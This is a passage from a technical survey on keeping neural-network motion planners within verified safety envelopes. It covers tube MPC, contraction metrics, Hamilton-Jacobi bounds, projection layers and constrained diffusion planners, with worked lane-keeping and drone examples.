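Without correction, the car can reach the edge of its lane after 18 steps. With correction, constraint tightening gives the range left for the reference:

[−0.9, 0.9] ⊖ [−0.25, 0.25] = [−0.65, 0.65]

The network may place the reference anywhere within 0.65 m of the lane centre.

The input limit needs tightening too. If the steering can move the car at most 0.15 m per step, the plan may use only 0.10 m, because the controller needs the other 0.05 m to correct for gusts. A plan that uses all 0.15 m can leave the controller no steering for corrections, and the 0.25 m bound then fails even though every gust lies in W.

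### Stopping the infinite sum

With several state variables, the infinite sum rarely has a closed form. Rakovic, Kerrigan and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant approximations of the minimal robust positively invariant set*, gave a way to stop after finitely many terms. Kouramas, Raković and colleagues, in *On the Minimal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, extended it to systems whose matrix F can itself vary within a known set, for instance because the friction is uncertain. For a single F, the method looks for a number of steps s and a factor α < 1 such that

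FˢW ⊆ αW

By then the feedback has shrunk an old disturbance to at most a fraction α of W. The set

S = (1 − α)⁻¹ (W ⊕ FW ⊕ … ⊕ Fˢ⁻¹W)

is then robustly invariant and contains the minimal set.

The proof follows one step of the dynamics, which multiplies every term of S by F and adds a new W. The last term becomes (1 − α)⁻¹FˢW, which fits inside α/(1 − α) times W. Adding the new W gives 1/(1 − α) times W, which is the first term of S. Each of the other terms becomes the next term of S, so the result lies inside S.

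In the lane example with s = 10, α is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107 and the first ten terms add up to 0.223 m. Dividing by 0.893 gives 0.25 m, the exact answer. With more state variables, S is usually a little too big, but Kouramas and colleagues show that the excess is at most ε in any coordinate if α ≤ ε/(ε + M), where M is the largest coordinate that the finite sum reaches. Their algorithm raises s until this holds, using only linear programs, or a direct formula if W is a box.

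Writing the set out explicitly can be much harder. With six state variables and a box for W, ten terms give a zonotope with 60 generators and up to 10.9 million faces. But engineers can tighten the constraints using only the set's support function, which is the sum of the ten terms' support functions.

A controller that has to test whether an error lies in the set needs an explicit description of the set. Trodden (2015), in *A One-step Approach to Computing a Polytopic Robust Positively Invariant Set*, fixes the directions of the faces in advance and solves a single linear program to find the smallest invariant set with faces in those directions. The choice of directions limits the accuracy. The number of faces needed to approximate a general convex set to a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension (Houska, Müller and Villanueva, 2024, *Polyhedral Control Design*).

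### Tube MPC

Mayne, Seron and Raković (2005), in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances*, combined an envelope of this kind with model predictive control. Before the machine runs, the engineer chooses K, computes a robustly invariant set S and tightens both constraints. If X is the safe set and U the set of allowed inputs, the plan has to satisfy

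z in X ⊖ S and v in U ⊖ KS

At each step the controller measures x, optimises a plan under these tighter constraints and applies u = v(0) + K(x − z(0)). The optimiser may start the plan at any z(0) for which x − z(0) lies in S, so the plan need not start at the measured state.

The freedom to start the plan away from the car's actual position matters near the edge of the safe set. If gusts have pushed the car to 0.80 m from the lane centre, it is still in its lane, but a plan starting there would immediately break the 0.65 m limit. The optimiser can start the plan at 0.65 m instead, because the 0.15 m difference is within the envelope. If the aim is to follow the lane centre and the car is within 0.25 m of it, the best plan is to stay at the centre while feedback corrects the car's offset.

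All the set computations are done in advance, so the optimisation while driving is barely harder than in ordinary MPC. Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, kept this structure but replaced the fixed gain with a piecewise linear feedback law, chosen by a linear program to keep the envelope and the corrections small. Their example has a position, a speed and one input, with disturbances of up to 0.5 in each state variable. The feedback matrices they report give an envelope that extends 0.925 in position (half the permitted maximum), 1.0 in speed (also half) and 0.88 in input (37%). An ordinary gain of K = (−1.17, −1.03) would narrow the position envelope to about 0.65 but use 87% of the input, leaving very little for the plan.

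The controller also needs the state x, but noisy sensors may measure only part of it. Lorenzetti and Pavone (2019) treat this case in *A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme*. They split the total error into an estimation error (the actual state minus its estimate) and a control error (the estimate minus the plan). The estimation error affects the control error, so separate bounds would allow combinations that cannot occur. They instead compute one invariant set for the pair and tighten the constraints by the sum of the two errors. To prove that the constraints hold, they show that the plan stays in the tightened sets and the error pair stays in its invariant set, so the plan plus the two errors stays in the original sets.

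This tube has a constant width, which is simple to use but larger than necessary at first. A car that starts on its reference can be at most 0.17 m from it after five steps, so a planner could in principle let the reference go out to 0.73 m at that point. Other versions of tube MPC use this room by tightening the constraints step by step, but they require more computation.

### Why nonlinear systems are harder

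In a nonlinear system, the plan no longer cancels out of the error equation. A car at 20 m/s with a heading error of θ moves sideways by 2 sin θ metres in a tenth of a second. A linear model replaces sin θ with θ. For headings within 0.2 radians (11°) of the lane direction, this introduces an error of at most 3 mm per step, which the engineer can add to W. At 0.6 radians the error is 7 cm, more than the displacement from the largest gust. A linear model with an enlarged disturbance set therefore suits lane keeping but not a tight turn.

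One remedy uses several linear models. Farid and Jungers, in *Binary Combinatorial Optimization-based Path Planning and Optimal Transition Control*, train a network that divides the state space into regions, with a linear model in each. They run tube MPC on these models and treat the network's approximation error as part of the disturbance, which they assume has a known bound. *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC for Difference-of-Convex Nonlinear Systems* (2026) instead encloses the nonlinear dynamics in a convex approximation and optimises the tube's cross-sections along with the plan. The cross-sections are polytopes that can change size but keep the same pattern of faces and corners, so each can be described by a fixed number of parameters.

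### Contraction metrics

Contraction theory compares neighbouring trajectories. A system is *contracting* if any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially when nothing disturbs them. To show this, engineers look for a metric: a matrix M(x), which may vary with the state, that assigns a small displacement δ the squared length δᵀM(x)δ. If this squared length always shrinks at a rate of at least 2λ, then

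d/dt (δᵀMδ) ≤ −2λ δᵀMδ

A chain of small displacements connects any two trajectories, so the distance between them, measured along the chain, shrinks at rate λ.

A disturbance keeps pushing the actual trajectory away from the reference while contraction pulls it back. Let d be the largest disturbance, and let the eigenvalues of M(x) lie between m₁ and m₂ everywhere. The tutorial by Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, proves that

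‖x(t) − z(t)‖ ≤ (V₀/√m₁) e^(−λt) + (d/λ) √(m₂/m₁) (1 − e^(−λt))

V₀ is the initial distance as measured by the metric, and its effect fades with time. What remains is a tube of radius

ρ = (d/λ) √(m₂/m₁)

The radius grows with the disturbance and shrinks with faster contraction. The square root comes from converting length under the metric to ordinary distance, and it equals one only if the metric weights all directions equally. In discrete time, d/(1 − a) replaces d/λ, where a is the factor by which distances shrink per step. The lane example has a = 0.8 and m₁ = m₂, which again gives 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 m.

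The formula can be very loose in more than one dimension. Consider a drone moving along a line, with gusts that accelerate it by up to 1 m/s². If p is its position error and q its velocity error, let the controller apply an acceleration of −4p − 4q. The constant metric

M = [2 1; 1 1]

then satisfies the contraction condition with λ = 1. Its eigenvalues are 0.38 and 2.62, so ρ = √(2.62/0.38) ≈ 2.6, in a norm that combines metres and metres per second. A drone with 2.6 m to spare on each side would be safe, but the actual worst case is a steady gust that holds it 0.25 m from the reference, where 4 × 0.25 m/s² balances the push.

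Part of the excess comes from replacing an ellipse with a circle. If the engineer keeps the ellipse δᵀMδ ≤ 1 and accounts for gusts acting only on the velocity, the bound on position falls to 1 m. A metric designed to tighten this bound can reduce it further. *Tube-Certified Trajectory Tracking for Nonlinear Systems With Robust Control Contraction Metrics* (2021) includes the disturbance in the search for the metric and controller, so an engineer can minimise the effect of gusts on chosen variables, such as position, and obtain a separate tube for the inputs.

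Contraction is especially useful for a learned planner because one metric covers every reference trajectory that obeys the dynamics within the region where the metric is valid. Finding the metric is the hard part. The inertia matrix can provide one for robot arms, but for most other systems engineers have to search for a matrix function that satisfies inequalities at every state, usually with the sums-of-squares methods described below. The controller can also be slow, because at every step it has to find the shortest path under the metric between the actual state and the reference.

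A tube of fixed width may also be too wide for a narrow gap. *Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (Lakshmanan, Gahlawat and Hovakimyan, 2020) adds an adaptive controller that estimates the disturbance and cancels most of it, so the designer can choose a narrower tube. This works for disturbances that act through the same channels as the inputs, such as an unexpected force along a drone's thrust. The disturbance must also change at a bounded rate, and the hardware limits how fast the controller can adapt.

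### Funnels from sums of squares

A funnel is an envelope made for one particular trajectory, and its size can change along the way. Engineers usually start by designing a tracking controller for the dynamics linearised along the reference. The same calculation supplies a quadratic function V(e, t) of the error, and the funnel consists of all errors with V(e, t) ≤ ρ(t), where ρ(t) now sets the size at time t. No trajectory can leave if, whenever V(e, t) = ρ(t),

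dV/dt ≤ dρ/dt for every w in W

At the boundary, in other words, V must not grow faster than the funnel does.

The one-dimensional error equation de/dt = −e + e³ + w, with |w| ≤ 0.2, shows how nonlinearity affects the envelope. The term −e is the feedback, and e³ is a nonlinear term that opposes it. An interval |e| ≤ r of constant size is a funnel if r − r³ ≥ 0.2, which holds for every r from 0.21 to 0.87. If the error starts above 0.88, the cubic term and the disturbance together can exceed the feedback, and the error can grow without limit. If the disturbance bound is above 0.385, no interval of constant size is a funnel. Without the cubic term, the model would be linear and would give an envelope for a disturbance of any size.

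With several variables, the computer has to show that a polynomial is never negative on the boundary of the funnel. This is hard in general, so the computer tries to write the polynomial as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 4x + 5 = (x − 2)² + 1 cannot be negative. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, can search for such decompositions. The solver typically alternates between finding the certificates and shrinking ρ(t). Some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares, so the search can miss a valid funnel, but any funnel it certifies is valid for the polynomial model, apart from rounding errors.

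The matrices grow quickly with the number of variables. A certificate of degree six needs a matrix with 35 rows for four variables, 455 for twelve and 2,300 for 22, and a single funnel requires many such certificates. Sharma, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2024), in *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics*, describe the approach as suited to polynomial dynamics of low and medium dimension. Engineers have to replace trigonometric functions or aerodynamic forces with polynomials and treat the approximation error as disturbance. Each new plan also needs its own funnel, and computing one takes too long for a network that replans several times a second. Funnels are most useful when engineers can prepare the trajectories in advance.

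### Hamilton-Jacobi tracking bounds

FaSTrack, which Herbert, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2017, drops the requirement that the plan obey the machine's full dynamics. The planner uses a very simple model, often just a point with a speed limit. The tracking controller uses the detailed model, and the calculation concerns the relative state r, which combines the machine's position relative to the planned point with its own speed, tilt and so on. The central quantity is

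V(r) = the largest future distance that the worst plan and disturbances can force from r, given the best possible tracking

Engineers compute V on a grid of relative states by solving a Hamilton-Jacobi equation backwards in time until the values stop changing. The set of relative states where V(r) equals its lowest value, c, is robustly invariant, and c is the tracking bound. The controller also uses the stored values to choose its input.

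For a drone moving along a line, the bound has a simple form. Suppose it can accelerate at 5 m/s² in either direction, gusts take away up to 1 m/s² of that, and the planned point moves at up to 2 m/s but can reverse instantly. The best strategy is to trail behind the point. If the drone is 1 m behind and moving at 2 m/s when the plan reverses, the two approach each other at a relative speed of 4 m/s. At 4 m/s², the drone needs 4²/(2 × 4) = 2 m of relative motion to match the new velocity, which leaves it 1 m on the other side. In general the bound is

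(planning speed)² / (maximum acceleration − disturbance)

Limiting the plan to 1 m/s reduces the bound from 1 m to 0.25 m.

This approach suits networks whose plans have sharp corners, such as the straight-line paths that Nath and colleagues obtained from a vision-language model. The bound is computed before the network produces a path, and it holds for any path that respects the speed limit. But it allows for a full reversal at any moment, even if the network never plans one, so a smooth plan gets the same bound as the worst plan the simple model permits.

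The method handles nonlinear dynamics and input limits directly, but its grid quickly becomes too large as state variables are added. With 50 points per dimension, two state variables need 2,500 points, four need about 6 million and six need about 16 billion. Herbert, Chen and colleagues handled a ten-dimensional drone model by splitting it into parts with four, four and two variables. Such a split works only if the parts hardly influence each other, so designers of most complex machines have to simplify the model or accept an approximate value function.

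### Learning the envelope

Neural networks can avoid some of these limits, but training alone does not guarantee the bound. Sharma and colleagues jointly train one network for the tracking controller and another for the contraction metric. The training loss penalises the size of the tube and violations of the inequalities that a valid metric must satisfy, evaluated at randomly drawn states, references, inputs and disturbances. This method needs neither polynomial dynamics nor a shortest-path search at every step.

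They tested the method in simulation on a drone moving in a vertical plane, a full quadrotor, a drone landing close to the ground and a two-link robot arm, with disturbances of up to 1 in the model's units. The quadrotor's tracking error, averaged over 100 runs, was 0.032 with the new method, 0.051 with an earlier learned metric that ignored disturbances in training, and 0.16 with a metric from conventional optimisation. On the other three systems, the two learned methods performed about equally. The new controller needed one-fiftieth of the computing time of the conventional one. The conventional controller did not work for the landing drone or the arm because low-degree polynomials describe their dynamics too poorly.

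The calculated tubes were also much smaller than those of the earlier learned metric, partly because the new tubes bound position alone, while the earlier method can only bound all state variables together. The planar drone found a route between obstacles with the new tube, but the earlier method's tube was so wide that no route was feasible.

In the tests, the tracking errors stayed inside the calculated tubes, usually with plenty of room, but this does not prove the bound. The theorem behind the tube requires the inequalities to hold everywhere, and the networks still violated them at some of the sampled points in training and testing. Sharma and colleagues outline a way to verify the inequalities everywhere. When every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, a function with Lipschitz constant L is negative everywhere if it is below −Lτ at each grid point. They derive the necessary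 Lipschitz constants but report no completed check. For the quadrotor, the actual and reference states alone have 20 coordinates, so even ten grid points per coordinate would require 10²⁰ checks.

Tsukamoto and colleagues describe a way to keep a proof valid when a network approximates a metric that engineers have already verified. They treat the learning error as a further disturbance, and the tube widens in proportion to it. The proof then requires a bound on the learning error that holds at every state the machine can visit, not only at the test points.

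In *Learning Uncertainty Tubes via Recurrent Neural Networks for Planning Robust Robot Motions* (2024), Wasiela, Ait Bouhsain and colleagues train a network to predict the size of the tube directly. Their quadrotor has an uncertain mass (±7%), centre of mass (±3 cm) and moments of inertia (±10%). The conventional calculation simulates the flight together with the sensitivity of each state variable to each parameter, then multiplies the sensitivities by the parameter ranges. For example, with a vertical gain of 25 N/m, a hovering drone that is 78 g heavier than expected hangs about 3 cm too low. The calculation for the whole quadrotor involves nearly a hundred differential equations, and a planner that tests thousands of candidate motions has to solve them again for each one.

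The recurrent network reads the planned velocities, accelerations and turning rates in order, carrying a memory from one step to the next. At each step it outputs the tube's radius along three axes, the motor commands and the tube around those commands. Wasiela and colleagues trained it on 8,000 simulated flights of 15 seconds and tested it on 1,000 others that reached higher speeds. A network without memory did noticeably worse, because the error at any moment depends on the earlier motion. Wasiela and colleagues also flew a real quadrotor through a virtual window. It passed through without touching the window when the planner used the predicted tubes, but collided when the planner ignored uncertainty.

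These tubes are estimates for two reasons. The sensitivity calculation assumes that small parameter changes have proportional effects, so even the tubes in the training data are approximate. The network is then trained to minimise the mean squared error, which penalises a tube that is 1 cm too narrow as much as one that is 1 cm too wide, although only the narrow one can cause a collision. An engineer could widen every prediction by the largest shortfall found on separate test flights, which would give a statistical guarantee for similar flights by the ranking argument used for gusts. This guarantee would cover the actual motion only if the shortfalls were measured against real or fully simulated flights, rather than against the approximate calculation.

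## Limiting the network's output to a set around the reference

The most direct way to keep a neural network's plan inside an envelope is to have the network output only an offset from a reference trajectory that engineers have already verified. The planned position is the reference plus the offset, so a hard limit on the offset keeps the plan inside the tightened set, whatever the network has learned.

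### How far and how fast the offset may move

In the lane example, with the lane centre as the verified reference, the network can safely hold any offset of up to 0.65 m. The limit changes if it can move the offset while driving. The tracking controller steers towards the current offset o(k), but by the next step the offset has become o(k+1). The error e = y − o therefore follows

e(k+1) = 0.8 e(k) + w(k) − (o(k+1) − o(k))

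and a change of offset acts on the error exactly like a gust. If the network may move the offset by 0.03 m per step, the largest total disturbance rises from 0.05 to 0.08 m, and the error bound grows from 0.25 m to 0.08/0.2 = 0.40 m. Tightening the lane by this amount leaves 0.50 m for the offset.

A rate limit of r metres per step reduces the range by 5r metres. At 0.01 m per step, the network's output can move up to 0.60 m from the centre, but it takes 60 steps (six seconds) to get there. At 0.06 m per step, it can reach its limit in six steps, but that limit is only 0.35 m. At 0.13 m per step, no range remains.

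The 0.50 m limit is stricter than necessary for an empty, straight lane. The extra 0.15 m of error is lag, and this simple car lags without overshooting, so it would stay in the lane with offsets of up to 0.65 m. The lag matters when the free space changes along the road. If a parked van narrows the lane, the chosen offset can be clear of the van before the car has reached that offset. A real car, whose steering acts through its heading, can also overshoot.

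A controller that receives the next offset in advance can add the planned change to its steering command. The change then cancels out of the error equation, and the full 0.65 m is available again. Both versions need up to 0.08 m of steering per step, well within the 0.15 m limit. But a network that replans at every step may revise the next offset after the controller has acted on it. The engineer then has to limit the size of these revisions and count them as disturbance.

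### Clipping, squashing and projection

For a single offset, clipping is enough. The software replaces any value above 0.50 m with 0.50 m, and any change above 0.03 m with 0.03 m. A permitted value always exists because the network can keep the previous offset. Clipping makes training harder, though. If the network outputs 0.8 m, a slightly different output gives the same clipped value, so the gradient is zero and provides no direction for adjusting the network. Squashing the raw output s with a smooth function, such as 0.5·tanh(s), avoids a gradient of exactly zero, but at s = 3 the slope is only 1% of its value at s = 0.

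A planner that outputs several future offsets must satisfy constraints that link them. Suppose the offset can change by at most 0.03 m per step, the current offset is 0.12 m, and the network outputs 0.10 m and 0.20 m for the next two steps. Clipping them in order gives 0.10 m and 0.13 m, which puts the whole correction on the second value. The closest permitted pair is 0.135 m and 0.165 m. Replacing a point with the nearest point of a set in this way is called *projection*.

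*ΠNET* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) builds a projection into the last layer of a network, so that training takes the correction into account. The layer accepts any convex set for which the required calculations are practical, including polytopes and ellipsoids, and the set may change with the network's input. The layer adds auxiliary variables that turn one hard projection into two easy ones. In the lane example, these variables would represent the changes between successive offsets. One projection is onto the set where the variables equal the actual changes, and it takes a matrix multiplication. The other is onto the set where every offset and every auxiliary variable is within its limits, and it takes clipping. The Douglas-Rachford algorithm, a standard operator-splitting method, alternates between the two, with a pull towards the network's raw output, and converges to the exact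 projection.

Training also requires the gradient of the projection. Storing and differentiating hundreds of iterations would take a lot of memory. Grontas and colleagues instead use the fact that one more iteration leaves the converged result s unchanged, so s = Φ(s, p), where p is the raw output and Φ is one iteration. Differentiating both sides gives

(I − ∂Φ/∂s) ds/dp = ∂Φ/∂p

and an iterative solver obtains the gradient from this linear system. In test problems with 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints, the method solved the vast majority of cases with constraint violations below 0.001 and costs within 5% of a conventional solver's. DC3, an earlier method that corrects violations with gradient steps, left unacceptably large violations on these problems. Replacing the custom projection with a general-purpose solver raised the training time to about 14 hours.

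Grontas and colleagues also trained a network to plan the motions of a fleet of vehicles from start to destination. The projection layer enforced the vehicles' dynamics and limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk for up to 750 time steps. The network could therefore learn to optimise goals for the whole fleet, such as area coverage, while the layer corrected each vehicle's plan separately. The layer did not prevent collisions between vehicles, because collision constraints are not convex, so the average of two safe plans can be unsafe. This limitation matters less when the network's output is restricted to a set around a verified reference, since the engineer can choose a convex set that contains no obstacle.

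The layer has to stop after finitely many iterations. When it stops, the equality constraints hold exactly, but the inequalities, including the limit on the offset, hold only approximately. To get a strict guarantee, an engineer can tighten the set by a further tolerance, say 1 mm, and check at run time that the remaining violation is smaller than this tolerance.

### A layer that never leaves its ellipsoid

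Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, avoid this problem for ellipsoids. Their layer starts at the centre of the set and moves towards the network's output in a fixed number of steps, and every intermediate point satisfies the constraint. The set contains all outputs u with

g(u) = (u − v)ᵀ M (u − v) ≤ 1

where v is the centre and the matrix M sets the shape. If p is the network's output, one step of the layer computes

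u ← u − γ [u − p + 2m g(u)ᵏ⁻¹ M(u − v)]

The term u − p pulls the point towards the network's output. The last term pulls it back towards the centre, and a larger exponent k concentrates this pull near the boundary. The layer uses a weight m of at least (√g(p) − 1)/(2λ₋), or zero if p is already inside, and a step size γ of at most 1/(1 + (4k − 2)mλ₊). Here λ₋ and λ₊ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M. The inward pull at the boundary is then at least as strong as any outward pull, and the limit on γ stops a point further inside from jumping across it.

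With an offset limit of 0.50 m, g(u) is 4u² and M is 4. If the network outputs 0.75 m, then √g(p) = 1.5, m = 0.0625 and, for k = 1, γ = 2/3. The first step goes from 0 to 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.50 m, which is the exact projection. The layer needs more steps for a long, thin ellipsoid, and Findeisen and colleagues bound the remaining distance to the exact projection. The output is feasible at every depth, so that distance affects only how well the machine performs its task.

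They tested the layer on a simulated drone that flies through mazes using 32 laser range measurements. A planner with a map covers the route with overlapping ellipsoids in position and velocity. From the current ellipsoid, the software calculates an ellipse of accelerations that keep the drone inside it until the next update. The network outputs an acceleration, and ten steps of the layer move it into the ellipse. Out of 108 flights in unseen narrow mazes, the numbers that reached the goal were:

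| Training examples | Layer in training and flight | Layer in flight only | No layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 60 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 102 | 90 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 102 | 102 |

The drone did not touch a wall in any of these flights. Training through the layer helped a lot when there were few examples. In one case, the drone stopped at a bend because of corrections from a layer used only in flight, while the network trained through the layer kept enough forward acceleration to continue. The advantage disappeared with more data, although Grontas and colleagues warn that adding a projection only after training can reduce performance.

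In a larger test, a network trained without the layer on 10,000 examples hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights. Adding the layer prevented all of these contacts, but fewer flights reached the goal. An untrained network hit a wall in every flight without the layer. Adding the layer prevented these contacts too, but no flight reached the goal.

The network and layer together took 22 microseconds per command on a laptop processor, compared with 0.8 milliseconds for the model predictive controller that supplied the training data. An earlier version with the same architecture used about 36 KiB of flash memory and less than 5 KiB of working memory on a small microcontroller. Even a cheap drone could run the network and layer, although a separate planner still has to supply the route and the ellipsoids.

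The proof of clearance covers only flight without disturbances. When Findeisen and colleagues simulated a sideways gust, some flights left their ellipsoid even though every acceleration satisfied the constraint. To cover gusts, the engineer would have to shrink the ellipsoid by the disturbance set before calculating the permitted accelerations from it.

### Constraints inside the denoising process

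Diffusion and flow-matching planners build a trajectory in many steps, so software can correct it along the way as well as at the end. The network can then adapt the rest of the plan to each correction. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, treat the denoising process itself as a system to control. Each waypoint x moves a little at every denoising step, and a control barrier function h limits this movement. If v is the waypoint's velocity in denoising time, it has to satisfy

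∇h(x)·v + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

As in a safety filter, the software picks the permitted velocity closest to the one the network produced.

Barrier functions normally keep a system safe if it starts safe, but denoising starts from random noise, so many waypoints begin outside the safe set. The barrier condition pushes them back towards it. With α(h) = 5h, a waypoint that starts 2 m outside can still be up to 2e⁻⁵ m, or 1.3 cm, outside after one unit of denoising time. *Safe Flow Matching* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) criticises SafeDiffuser for relying on a safe start, and replaces the constant 5 with a factor that grows without limit as denoising ends. With a factor of 1/(1 − t), the same waypoint is at most 1 m outside at t = 0.5, at most 20 cm outside at t = 0.9, and in the safe set at t = 1.

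The criticism applies to SafeDiffuser's basic version. Xiao and colleagues also describe a version whose constraint starts loose enough for the initial noise to satisfy it and tightens until it matches the real one at the last step. They designed this version for a different problem, which they call a local trap. In the basic version, a waypoint that has become safe can no longer cross an obstacle. If noise places some waypoints to the left of a parked van and the rest to the right, they stay there. Each waypoint is safe, but the finished plan jumps from one side to the other, and a car following it would hit the van.

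Both proofs also treat denoising as a continuous process, but software takes finite steps, and a long step can move a waypoint past the safe boundary. *ASAP* (Huang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) therefore constrains where the next step ends. It uses the signed distance to the boundary as h. Outside the safe set, h changes by exactly 1 m for every metre moved towards the nearest safe point, so a linear constraint gives the exact result even for a long step. The planner can then produce a safe plan in a single step. In a simulated maze, it satisfied every constraint in 0.06 seconds per plan, while SafeDiffuser took 17 seconds to do the same.

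With one step, ASAP amounts to projecting the finished plan onto the safe set. To test whether earlier corrections help, Huang and colleagues had a simulated arm stack blocks with four-step plans. All versions satisfied the constraints, but those with earlier corrections scored higher on the task. The average score was 1.15 with projection of only the final plan, 1.45 with full projection at every step, and 1.75 with constraints that started loose and tightened gradually.

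### Safe plans that lead to unsafe motion

All these proofs concern denoising time rather than the physical time in which collisions happen. *PC-Diffuser* objects that "the diffusion index is not rollout time". A proof that waypoints enter the safe set and stay there during denoising does not show that the machine can follow them. Xiao and colleagues leave safety between waypoints to a separate low-level controller.

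Experiments support the objection. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a limit on the height of its torso, Huang and colleagues found no violations in SafeDiffuser's plans. *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test that also checked the executed motion. SafeDiffuser's plans again satisfied the constraint, but the robot violated it in 85% of runs, and in 99% of runs with SafeFlowMatcher, the flow-matching planner by Yang, Jang and Han. The effect was smaller for a wheeled robot in a simulated warehouse, which entered the forbidden region in 19% of runs with SafeDiffuser and 11% with SafeFlowMatcher.

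The correction moves each waypoint separately, so it may produce a sequence that the machine cannot follow. It also tends to leave waypoints exactly on the boundary, where the slightest tracking error causes a violation. Constraint tightening solves this second problem. In the lane example, the denoising process would have to keep waypoints within 0.65 m of the centre instead of 0.9 m. If the waypoints also obey the car's dynamics and the tightened steering limit, the guarantee depends only on the finished plan, not on how the planner produced it.

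Several later methods build the dynamics into the planner:

- He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Planning with Model-Based Diffusion via Constraint Optimization and Adaptive Scheduling*, denoise sequences of inputs, using a known model in place of a trained network. When a candidate comes too close to an obstacle, they replace the free space with the half-space on the candidate's side. This makes the constraint convex, so they can project the inputs and simulate the motion again. The algorithm then averages the candidates, however, so the result can still hit an obstacle.
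- Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *D-SafeMPC*, run model predictive control with dynamics and safety constraints at every denoising step. The optimiser can fail if it starts from a poor trajectory, so they first use barrier functions to nudge the plan away from obstacles. The nudging alone guarantees nothing.
- *PC-Diffuser* simulates how the vehicle would follow the waypoints and applies its constraint to that motion.

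Jang and colleagues make denoising time the same as physical time, so their planner generates one future state per control step. A tracking controller turns that state into an input, and a barrier function filters the input before the robot carries it out. For a plan of 384 states and 256 denoising steps, this takes 384 small optimisations, whereas correcting every state at every denoising step takes 98,304. On Hopper, the method had no violations and took about 7 milliseconds per action, compared with about a second for SafeDiffuser. It scored 51.4, compared with 57.4 for the same planner without the filter.

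On one simulated racing track, 20% of runs still violated the constraint with the filter, down from 97% without it. Jang and colleagues do not prove that the filter can always find a permitted input, and in the largest maze it sometimes could not. All four methods use models without disturbances, so a guarantee for a real machine in wind would still need an envelope.

### Steering through backward reachable sets

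A network can also act as the tracking controller. Xu and colleagues start with a nominal trajectory from a conventional planner. Working backwards from the target, they calculate a set of states for each step from which the machine can still reach the target safely. A state belongs to the set for step k if some permitted input takes it into the set for step k + 1 under every disturbance in W. For nonlinear systems, they linearise the dynamics along the trajectory and add a bound on the linearisation error to W.

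Suppose the car has to finish within 0.20 m of the lane centre. Steering can move it 0.15 m per step, and a gust can undo 0.05 m of that. The car can then be up to 0.30 m from the centre one step before the end, or 0.40 m two steps before, and still finish in range. Seven steps before the end, it can be anywhere in the lane.

For each step, Xu and colleagues train a small network to steer the state into the next set. The network outputs an offset from the nominal input. Its structure makes the offset zero when the state is on the nominal trajectory, a tanh function bounds the offset, and clipping enforces the input limits. For each step they draw 100 states from the set, 60 of them near the boundary, where steering is hardest, and use 70 of the 100 for training. They shrink the next set to allow for disturbances. The loss measures how far the next state would be from the centre of this smaller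 set and adds an exponential penalty if the state falls outside it.

The calculation proves that every state in the sets has a suitable input, but not that the network outputs it. If the car is 0.30 m from the centre with one step left, it needs the full 0.15 m of steering. If the network steers only 0.14 m, a gust can leave the car 0.21 m from the centre, outside the target. Training checks only 70 states per step and tolerates small errors at those states. Software that bounds a network's output over whole sets could in principle verify the controller, but Xu and colleagues consider this impractical for systems with many state variables or long trajectories.

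They therefore give a statistical guarantee. For each of three nominal trajectories of a simulated car, they ran 1,000 trials from random starting states, and all 3,000 avoided the obstacles and reached the target. By the ranking argument used for gusts, a new trial succeeds with a probability of at least 99.9%. The simulated disturbances were up to three times as large as the disturbance set used in the design, but they were independent from step to step, so the trials are weak evidence of how the car would handle a steady push from one side.

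The network also worked from some starting states outside the calculated sets. In one case, it reached the target from a state where an earlier controller, which solves an optimisation problem at every step, found no permitted input. The sets contain only states from which success is certain under the cautious linearised model, so success may still be possible from states outside them.

A projection layer could in principle restore the worst-case guarantee when the car starts inside the sets. Under the linearised model, the inputs that lead safely from a given state into the next set form a convex set, and the backward calculation proves that it is never empty. Projecting the network's output onto this set at every step would keep the car in the sequence of sets all the way to the target, for every disturbance in W. This would require solving a small optimisation problem at each step, which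 Xu and colleagues trained a network to avoid.

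## Choosing only from trajectories verified in advance

A network that outputs offsets or waypoints can produce infinitely many motions, so software has to correct or check every output. Engineers can avoid this by verifying a limited number of trajectories before the machine runs. They compute an envelope around each trajectory, discard those whose envelopes touch an obstacle, and let the network choose among the rest. A bad choice may waste time, but it cannot cause a collision as long as the assumptions behind the envelopes hold.

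### Funnels joined end to end

In *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries*, Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer (2021) trained networks to choose from a library of short maneuvers, such as lane changes. Each maneuver has its own tracking controller and a funnel, which reachability software computes in advance. Funnel libraries come from earlier work in robust control. In *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning*, Majumdar and Tedrake (2016) computed funnels offline and joined them at run time, when the robot first detected the obstacles around it.

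One maneuver can safely follow another only if the machine is sure to end the first inside the starting set of the second. If F_j(t) is the funnel of maneuver j at time t, and the maneuver lasts for a time T_j, then maneuver k can follow it if

F_j(T_j) ⊆ F_k(0)

In the lane example with gusts of up to 0.05 m, suppose that every maneuver lasts ten steps and its funnel covers cars that start within 0.30 m of the reference. Feedback shrinks the initial error to about 0.03 m and the gusts add at most about 0.22 m, so the car finishes within 0.26 m. This is inside the next funnel, so the car can chain maneuvers indefinitely. If the funnels cover only cars that start within 0.20 m, the car may finish 0.24 m away, outside the next funnel. A real car's heading and speed must also lie within the next funnel.

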